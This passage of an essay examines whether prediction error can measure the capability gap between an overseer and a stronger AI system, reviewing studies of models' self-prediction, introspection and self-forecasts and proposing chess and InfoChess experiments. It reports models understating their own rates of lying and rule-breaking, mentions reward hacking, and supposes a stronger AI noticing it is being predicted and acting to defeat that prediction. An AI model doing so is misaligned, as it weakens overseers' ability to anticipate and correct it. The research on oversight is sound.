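Explanations of the classifier did little to improve the predictors' forecasts. One method of explaining how the classifier recognized dentists produced the words "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", while another produced "Dentistry" and "teeth". On a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, predictors averaged 71.2 percent with either kind of explanation. On movie reviews, the predictors labeled nearly every review correctly, whatever information they had, so they must have missed nearly all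 the classifier's errors. A predictor can therefore fail because it is better at the task than the target. Telling the predictors explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made their forecasts worse.

In Poché and colleagues' study, the explanations helped the predictors most when the right answer was hard to guess, such as when the classifier had to distinguish anger from annoyance.

Hiding the category names prevents a predictor from solving the task, since the choices become "Class 1" and "Class 2". But it also lets an explanation succeed just by revealing which class is which. To test this, the researchers wrote explanations that only named the class. These beat every real explanation method, though they contained no information about how the classifier worked.

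Explanations written by language models have a related problem, because much of their content is about the question rather than the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), giving a predictor a Llama model's reasoning increased its exact matches with that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy on other models by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters as much. Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanation from the model being predicted with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The predicted model's own explanations helped more in every family, but the difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 points out of a normalized gain of 30 to 36 points.

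### Models that predict themselves

If prediction error measured a capability gap, a stronger model should predict a weaker one with little error. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this while investigating whether models have private knowledge of themselves. Its method, *cross-prediction*, trains two models on the same facts about one of them and compares how well each predicts that model.

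The questions are about a property of the answer the target would give. Suppose the target would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". Asked for the second character of its response, it should say "u", without first writing out the response. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. They tested how well both models predicted Llama's behavior on new tasks, then repeated the experiment with the models' roles swapped.

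| Target | Accuracy predicting itself (percent) | Accuracy of the other model (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with 31.8 percent accuracy, slightly below the 36.6 percent Llama reached when predicting GPT-4o. The difference may exist only because one model is easier to predict than the other. GPT-4o's errors about Llama don't show that Llama is more capable. More training wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples.

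Binder and colleagues interpret the advantage of self-prediction as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model has access to facts about itself that an outsider can't learn from its behavior. In a second experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, without training it to change its answers to the hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

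A simpler explanation for the first result is that any two models differ, and each is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, including some that were nearly identical, such as models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured which of two sentences or words each model gave a higher probability, then asked the models in plain language which was better. If models introspect, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

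Song and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better one's statements matched the other's probabilities, with no further advantage when the two were the same model. They point out that Binder's team didn't control for similarity, beyond training both models on the same facts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Song's team didn't train models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did poorly before training, at about the level of always guessing the most common answer. Similarity also doesn't easily explain the experiment with the changed GPT-4o. But later work has mostly found less self-knowledge. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own and each other's behavior. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted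 itself. These are small models, so larger ones might do better. Even in Binder's study, GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself (76.5 against 74.5 percent) at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user questioned its answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter test, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about itself is more reliable than any method available to an outsider with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance, or than those of other models that read the same sentences.

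It doesn't matter much for measuring a capability gap whether the advantage comes from introspection or similarity. In either case, part of the prediction error comes from the predictor being a different system, and would remain if the two were equally capable. So when a small model mispredicts a large one, we need to know how well an equally large model from another developer would have predicted the large one. Similarity can also hide a gap, because a small model that shares a large one's training and behaves similarly may predict it well on ordinary questions.

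### Looking inside the target

A predictor might do better if it could look inside the target. Karvonen and colleagues gave some of their predictors tools that read a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third breaks them into labeled features.

The researchers first collected real oddities in models' behavior. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misdescribed a short function that adds its second input to a random number smaller than its first. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating model renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts.

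A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it shifted the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. None of the three tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for two targets and for predictors from three developers.

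The tools' output changed some forecasts, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. It usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would alter and the behavior in question, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behavior, the tool that writes descriptions stated such a connection in only 0.6 percent of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictors run the target on the edited prompt, since that would have given them the answer, just as working through Deep Blue's program by hand would give its next move. They also left out behavior that varied for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a small change in wording. Excluding it makes sense for comparing explanations, but it removes some of the least predictable behavior from the test.

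### Models' accounts of themselves

We could also ask a model what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' forecasts of their own behavior with what they did in nine evaluations of behaviors such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules. They tested nine models from six developers, including three frontier models that they ran both with and without reasoning. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the forecast and actual rates of a behavior across different situations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts tracked the differences between situations perfectly.

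| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

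Seeing the questions helped predict the model's behavior, but asking the model about itself didn't. When asked, a model apparently describes how AI assistants tend to behave rather than how it differs from them. Models also rated themselves too favorably, giving rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models' accounts of themselves weren't detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

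An overseer who relied on other models' behavior would do best on average, but how well this works varies widely between evaluations. The correlation was 0.83 for which subjects a model answers correctly and 0.89 for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It was only −0.09 and 0.38 in two evaluations of whether a model breaks policy while acting as an agent. Models also forecast their own behavior poorly in those two evaluations, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22. They had seen only the start of each task, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction may partly explain the poor forecasts.

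### Short answers and long plans

Most of the other forecasts concern a single short answer, which even a weak predictor can often guess. On a yes-or-no question, a blind guess is right half the time. A doctor and a student may also give the same diagnosis, even if the doctor knows much more. A more capable agent has more room to differ from a weaker one when it acts strategically, because it can choose steps whose purpose becomes clear only later.

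Binder and colleagues found this limit even when models predicted themselves. Their trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a movie review they would write. The researchers suspect that a model can internally simulate a word or two of its own output, but not a whole page. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure to free text is an open problem.

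To test Vingean uncertainty in language models, we would have to give a stronger model a long task with a clear goal and have a weaker predictor forecast both the model's next steps and whether it would succeed, which none of these studies did.

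## Turning prediction error into a scale for the capability gap

Chess is a good place to test whether prediction error can measure a capability gap, because ratings measure the gap independently. If we learned how many bits of excess cross-entropy correspond to each gap between agents of known strength, we might later estimate an unknown gap from the bits alone.

The experiment could start with 24 chess programs, six at each of four ratings (1000, 1400, 1800 and 2200). The six programs at each rating should be of different kinds, such as engines that search, networks that learned from their own games, and networks that learned from human games. All 24 play each other, so that their ratings belong to one pool. Precise ratings take many games. Monroe and colleagues found over 2,000 games that Leela was 112 points stronger with their new network than with an older one, and the margin of error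 was still 7 points. In another of their tournaments, with 200 games between each pair of programs, the margins were 36 to 42 points.

Next we collect 5,000 positions from these games, drawing equally on all the programs. Each program plays every position 30 times with different seeds so we can estimate its target entropy. Then each program forecasts all the others' moves. Every predictor gets the same time per forecast and the same number of the target's earlier games to learn from. An engine that only evaluates moves can turn its evaluations into probabilities with a formula like Regan's, fitted to those earlier games.

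We enter each predictor's excess cross-entropy on each target in a grid. There are 552 results, leaving out the programs' predictions of themselves. Averaged by rating, they might look like this (the numbers are invented, in bits per move):

| Predictor's rating | Target rated 1000 | Target rated 1400 | Target rated 1800 | Target rated 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
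| 1400 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1800 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

When the target is the stronger program, the excess here rises by 0.1 bits for every 100 points of gap. If a weaker program predicted a new, stronger one with an excess of 0.9 bits, we would subtract the 0.3 bits found between equally strong programs and estimate a gap of 600 points.

We can't tell from one measurement which program is stronger. An excess of 0.5 bits could mean that the target is 200 points stronger than the predictor or 800 points weaker. To find out which, we swap the programs' roles. The excess would then be 0.35 bits in the first case and 1.1 bits in the second.

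The experiment would succeed if the excess were near zero between equals, rose steadily with the gap, and were larger when weaker programs predict stronger ones than when stronger programs predict weaker ones. The invented grid fails the first condition, since equals have an excess of 0.3 bits. It would still be usable if that excess were the same for nearly every pair of equals, because we could subtract it. A stricter test is to fit the scale to 20 of the programs, estimate the ratings of the other four from the forecasts alone, and compare the estimates with their real ratings. The ratings cover a range of only 1,200 points, so the scale would be useful with an average error of 50 points but nearly worthless with an average error of 500.

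The experiment would fail if the excess hardly changed along a row, if it were the same in both directions, or if programs predicted their own kind well and every other kind badly, regardless of rating. All three outcomes are plausible. In theory, a gap of 800 points guarantees an excess of only 0.06 bits per move, so the excess might hardly change along a row. When Binder and colleagues had two language models predict each other, the stronger one did slightly worse.

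### InfoChess

The game InfoChess, which is designed around prediction, supplies part of this experiment. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) introduces the game and six programs that play it. Players try to work out where the opponent's king is, and there are no captures. On each of 25 turns, a player moves one ordinary piece and then the king, each by one square, and assigns every square on the board a probability of holding the opponent's king. The player's score for the turn is the probability assigned to that king's true square. A player sees the squares around each of their pieces and along the usual lines of their rooks and bishops, but the opponent's pawns block the view.

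| Agent | How it moves its other pieces | How it moves its king | How it guesses where the enemy king is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | At random | Evenly over the squares it can't see |
| VisMax | To reveal as many new squares as possible | At random | Evenly |
| BeliefMax | To gain as much information as it expects to, given its guess | At random | With a trained network |
| HidingVisMax | Like VisMax | To the square the opponent is least likely to see | Evenly |
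| HidingBeliefMax | Like BeliefMax | Like HidingVisMax | With a trained network |
| RL agent | As it learned through practice | As it learned through practice | With a trained network |

Murphy ran 200 matches between each pair of agents. Guessing with the network raised an agent's score, and hiding the king lowered its opponent's. HidingBeliefMax, which does both, was the strongest of the five agents that follow fixed rules. The RL agent, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with the score as reward), beat all five.

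But BeliefMax, which doesn't hide its king, did best against the RL agent, and VisMax did slightly better against it than HidingVisMax did. Murphy suspects that the RL agent learned to exploit hiding, because a king that always heads for the best hiding place moves less randomly. A scale with a single number for strength would misplace some of these agents, because it relies on the assumption that an agent that is stronger against most opponents is stronger against all of them, which isn't quite true here.

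Murphy also measured each agent's cross-entropy on the king's true square, as if someone revealed it every turn. Against most opponents, this stayed close to the entropy of the agent's own guess, so the agents were about as surprised as they should have expected to be. The two measures diverged in matches against the RL agent.

A second measure counts only what the player sees. After a move, the king either appears on some square or stays hidden. If the player gave a total probability of 60 percent to the squares that remain hidden, and the king stays hidden, the surprisal is 0.74 bits, however the player divided the 60 percent among those squares. This measure showed little mismatch against the weaker agents but did show one against the RL agent late in the game, which suggests that the RL agent moves its king where the network doesn't expect it.

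So the network predicted the strongest agent worst, as we would hope. However, it had learned from 10,000 games between Random and VisMax, neither of which hides its king. The network may have failed against the RL agent because it had never seen such play, in which case training it on the RL agent's games would remove the mismatch. The table also includes only two kinds of predictor, the network and the even guess, so the results can't show how forecasts improve as the predictor gets stronger. Murphy didn't estimate the target's own randomness separately, so we don't know how much of the prediction error exceeds it. And the rules of InfoChess link skill to unpredictability, because a player wins partly by being hard to predict, whereas in ordinary chess a surprising move helps only if it is also a good one.

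The measure based on what a player sees could be useful outside games. An overseer who sees only part of an AI system's behavior can calculate the excess on that part. Murphy points out that this excess can't be larger than the excess on the whole behavior, so it gives a minimum for the whole.

### Confounds and repairs

An agent can be much better at acting than at predicting. Stockfish plays far better than Maia but predicts amateurs' moves far worse, so it might look like the weaker program in a grid of prediction errors. Training every predictor on the same examples of the target's moves helps correct for this. We can also measure each predictor's error on equally capable agents and subtract it from the other errors in that predictor's row.

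It would be a mistake to go further and let the fit choose a separate correction for every predictor and every target. If the excess rises in a straight line with the gap, we can write it as

0.001 × (target's rating − predictor's rating)

which is the same as a correction of 0.001 × rating for each target, minus a correction of 0.001 × rating for each predictor. The corrections would absorb the whole effect, and the fit would find that the gap explained nothing. This is why the corrections have to come from pairs of equals, where there is no gap to absorb.

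Equally capable agents may also differ in style. If the excess between equals averages 0.3 bits but ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 across pairs, an excess of 0.9 bits could mean a gap of anywhere from 400 to 800 points. We can narrow this range by also testing the predictor on a model related to the target. Suppose a small language model predicts a large one from another developer. If that developer also has a small model about as capable as the predictor, we can subtract the predictor's excess on that small model from its excess on the large one. This removes the effect of style only to the extent that the developer's two models share it.

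When several actions are equally good, a predictor pays for not knowing which one the target will happen to choose. Say an engine can win in four equally good ways, and a club player gives each a probability of 5 percent. His surprisal at the move is

−log₂ 0.05 = −log₂ 0.20 − log₂ (0.05/0.20) = 2.32 + 2.00 bits

The 2.32 bits come from his doubt that the engine would play any of the winning moves. We should leave out the other 2 bits, which come from the choice among those moves. To do this, we need a judge, such as a stronger engine, to confirm that the four moves are equally good.

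Some agents randomize on purpose. Suppose a player in a simplified poker hand holds the winning cards half the time and worthless cards the other half, and may bet an amount equal to the pot. His best strategy is to bet all his winning hands and half his worthless ones. A third of his bets are then bluffs, so an opponent who calls them breaks even. When his cards are worthless, his choice is effectively a coin toss, so his target entropy is 1 bit even for a forecaster who can see the cards. An expert who knows the strategy has an excess of zero. A novice who thinks the player bets only 10 percent of his worthless hands has an excess of 0.74 bits. Subtracting the target entropy therefore isolates the error that comes from the novice's misunderstanding of how often to bluff. We should also report the target entropy, which takes many hands to estimate, because this player's randomness is part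 of his skill.

For language models, the result depends heavily on what we count as an action. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 1/4 that an AI agent will email a supplier, and the agent sends an email of 100 tokens. The action has a surprisal of 2 bits. If the predictor averages 1 bit per token on the text, the email adds another 100 bits, nearly all of them from wording. A plan of ten steps, each with a probability of 1/4 given the steps before it, has a surprisal of only 20 bits if we don't count wording. We have to fix the unit before the experiment and use it for every pair. The action is probably the best unit for most purposes, with a judge grouping texts that amount to the same thing. The judge has to check for small changes that matter, since a changed account number in an invoice matters more than a rewritten paragraph.

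Tasks with few options limit how large a gap the scale can measure. A predictor that has no idea what the target will do can assign equal probability to every option, which limits its excess to 1 bit on a yes-or-no question and 4.3 bits among 20 chess moves. With the slope of the invented grid, 1 bit corresponds to a gap of 700 points, so yes-or-no questions couldn't distinguish a gap of 700 points from one of 2,000. Evaluators can address this by choosing tasks with many options and recording any result close to blind guessing as a lower bound on the gap.

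### The action the predictor never listed

In chess, a predictor can give every legal move some probability because the rules determine what the legal moves are, but outside games there is no such list of options. Suppose a shopkeeper expects a rival supermarket to cut its prices, advertise more or stay open later, and gives these probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If the supermarket instead buys the building he rents, his surprisal is infinite, because he gave that a probability of zero.

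Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* is about agents whose strategies we can't fully anticipate. The classic cause is superior intelligence, but an agent that is less competent than people overall can also surprise them if it searches options that people have trouble thinking about. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are of this kind.

The simplest remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". With 5 percent in reserve, the shopkeeper's surprisal at the purchase is 4.3 bits, and the reserve adds only 0.07 bits to his surprisal whenever the supermarket does something on his list. But his surprisal at the purchase would be 10 bits with a reserve of 0.1 percent and 20 bits with one in a million, so if he picked the size of the reserve without much thought, the result is finite but arbitrary.

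A track record makes the reserve less arbitrary. If 10 of the supermarket's last 200 moves weren't on his list, 5 percent is a sensible reserve, and we can check it against the next 200. He can then estimate how often to expect a move he hasn't thought of, even though he can't say what it will be. This works only if the future resembles the past, so any such record would be misleading for an agent that saves its best idea for when it matters most.

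The reserve also lets a predictor avoid any surprisal by listing nothing and putting 100 percent on "something else". To prevent this, we can divide the reserve among particular actions by a fixed rule, such as the probability that a chosen language model gives to a written description of each. If the model gives the description of the purchase a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, the shopkeeper's surprisal is 4.3 + 40 = 44.3 bits. The 40 bits depend on the wording and the model. They cancel if we compare him with another shopkeeper who also missed the purchase, but not with one who listed it. It is more informative to report the excess on the listed actions separately from the share of actions that weren't on the list.

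Arbital also describes a *strong* form of uncontainability, in which we wouldn't recognize the winning strategy even if we saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look useless to him because he wouldn't know the facts that make it work. A longer list of possible strategies wouldn't help him, because even if it included the air conditioner, he would give it a low probability.

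We could test for this by showing the predictor the target's choice and asking, before anyone knows the result, whether it will work. If the shopkeeper sees at once that buying the building will ruin him, he only failed to think of it. If he thinks a plan is pointless and it then succeeds, the target probably knew something he didn't. Over many cases, this separates a lack of imagination from a lack of knowledge. It also identifies agents that are merely odd, because their strange plans usually fail.

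Rules also don't always restrict an agent to a list of moves, so the ceiling on a simple domain holds only while the agent stays inside that domain. Arbital imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

### What could replace the chess rating

General AI systems have no Elo rating that covers everything they do. One substitute is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from the research organization Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

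Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index, which Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method gives better-justified margins of error and the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gives a 72 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

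These percentages measure how certain we can be about which agent is more capable. If the probability that Astra is more capable is 99 percent, we can be nearly certain of the order, but the gap could still be small. An expected score of 0.99 in chess, by contrast, implies a gap of 800 Elo points. To estimate the size of the capability gap, we would have to fit the prediction error to the difference in ECI points, which doesn't translate directly into an expected score as an Elo difference does.

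A single index can also hide differences between subject areas. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, using Epoch's scores at the time, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If Fable 5.1 had to predict Astra's programming decisions, it would be the weaker agent by the overall index but the stronger one by the software index, so the index should match the kind of task in the experiment.

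The other well-known candidate is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. This has a more natural unit, since we can express a gap as a number of doublings. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

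The estimates become less certain as models improve. METR's test needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made an upper limit difficult to set. Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the rate Faisal gives.

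The choice of tasks and statistical method also matters. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier models. Such a correction changes the gaps between models, so it would also change any scale fitted to those gaps.

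METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real horizons are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest, and that the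 difference is growing.

A more specific problem for a scale of unpredictability is that none of METR's original tasks involved other autonomous agents, a caveat from METR that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A model that can work alone for a week might still be bad at anticipating or outwitting an opponent. It is also unclear where human overseers belong on a scale of task length, since a person given a month can often finish a month-long task.

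A direct contest is probably the best way to compare the strength of a particular predictor and target. We can give both the same tasks, have judges pick the better result without knowing whose it is, and convert the target's share of wins into Elo points. This measures the gap on the tasks we care about, and a person can compete. The contest needs judges who can recognize the better result, and they become harder to find as the target improves.

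### Beyond the gaps we have observed

We would most like to use the scale on a target so far ahead that we can't measure its strength directly. But the gap would then probably be larger than any in the experiment.

Different curves can fit the same small gaps and disagree about large ones. Suppose one researcher fits a straight line to the grid, after subtracting the 0.3 bits between equals, and another fits a curve that levels off at 2 bits:

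excess = 2 × (1 − e^(−gap/1800))

| Gap in Elo points | Excess on the line (bits) | Excess on the curve (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1,200 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 4,000 | 4.00 | 1.78 |

If the largest gap in their data is 800 points, the two differ by at most 0.08 bits, and differences in style could easily hide a discrepancy that small. Then they test a new engine and find an excess of 1.8 bits. The first researcher concludes that the engine is 1,800 points stronger than the predictor, and the second concludes that it is about 4,100 points stronger.

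Researchers can partly check this by fitting the scale to pairs up to 800 points apart and testing it on pairs 1,200 points apart. That would be enough to reject one of these two formulas. But a formula that passes at 1,200 points can still fail at 3,000, and data become scarce at the highest ratings. Monroe and colleagues' main test set of 884,049 positions had only 205 from games rated above 2850, so they had to collect more games to compare predictors at that level.

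The same rating gap may also reflect different kinds of advantage at different levels. A player rated 1400 beats one rated 1000 largely by making fewer obvious mistakes, which the weaker player might learn to foresee. Near perfect play, the stronger engine's advantage may come from a few moves per game whose purpose the weaker engine can't see, and the two might agree on almost all the others. The bits per 100 points could therefore rise or fall as ratings increase, and a grid that stops at 2200 doesn't show which.

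A more capable target can also behave in new ways. In InfoChess, the measure based on what a player sees showed little mismatch against the weaker agents, so a scale fitted only to them would have been nearly flat. The mismatch appeared only against the RL agent, which had learned to move in ways that nobody had programmed. A much stronger AI system might similarly use actions that no predictor had listed, or notice that someone was predicting it and choose its actions accordingly.

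Several of the repairs fail when the judge doesn't understand the target's actions, because the judge has to decide which actions are equally good, which texts amount to the same action, and whether the target did better than the predictor. If the judge can't see that two of the target's plans are equally good, the predictor's uncertainty about which one the target will choose counts toward the gap, and the estimate comes out too high. If the judge wrongly treats a brilliant plan and an ordinary one as the same, the estimate comes out too low. An excess larger than any in the grid is therefore a reason to suspect a larger gap, but the size of that gap would be a guess.
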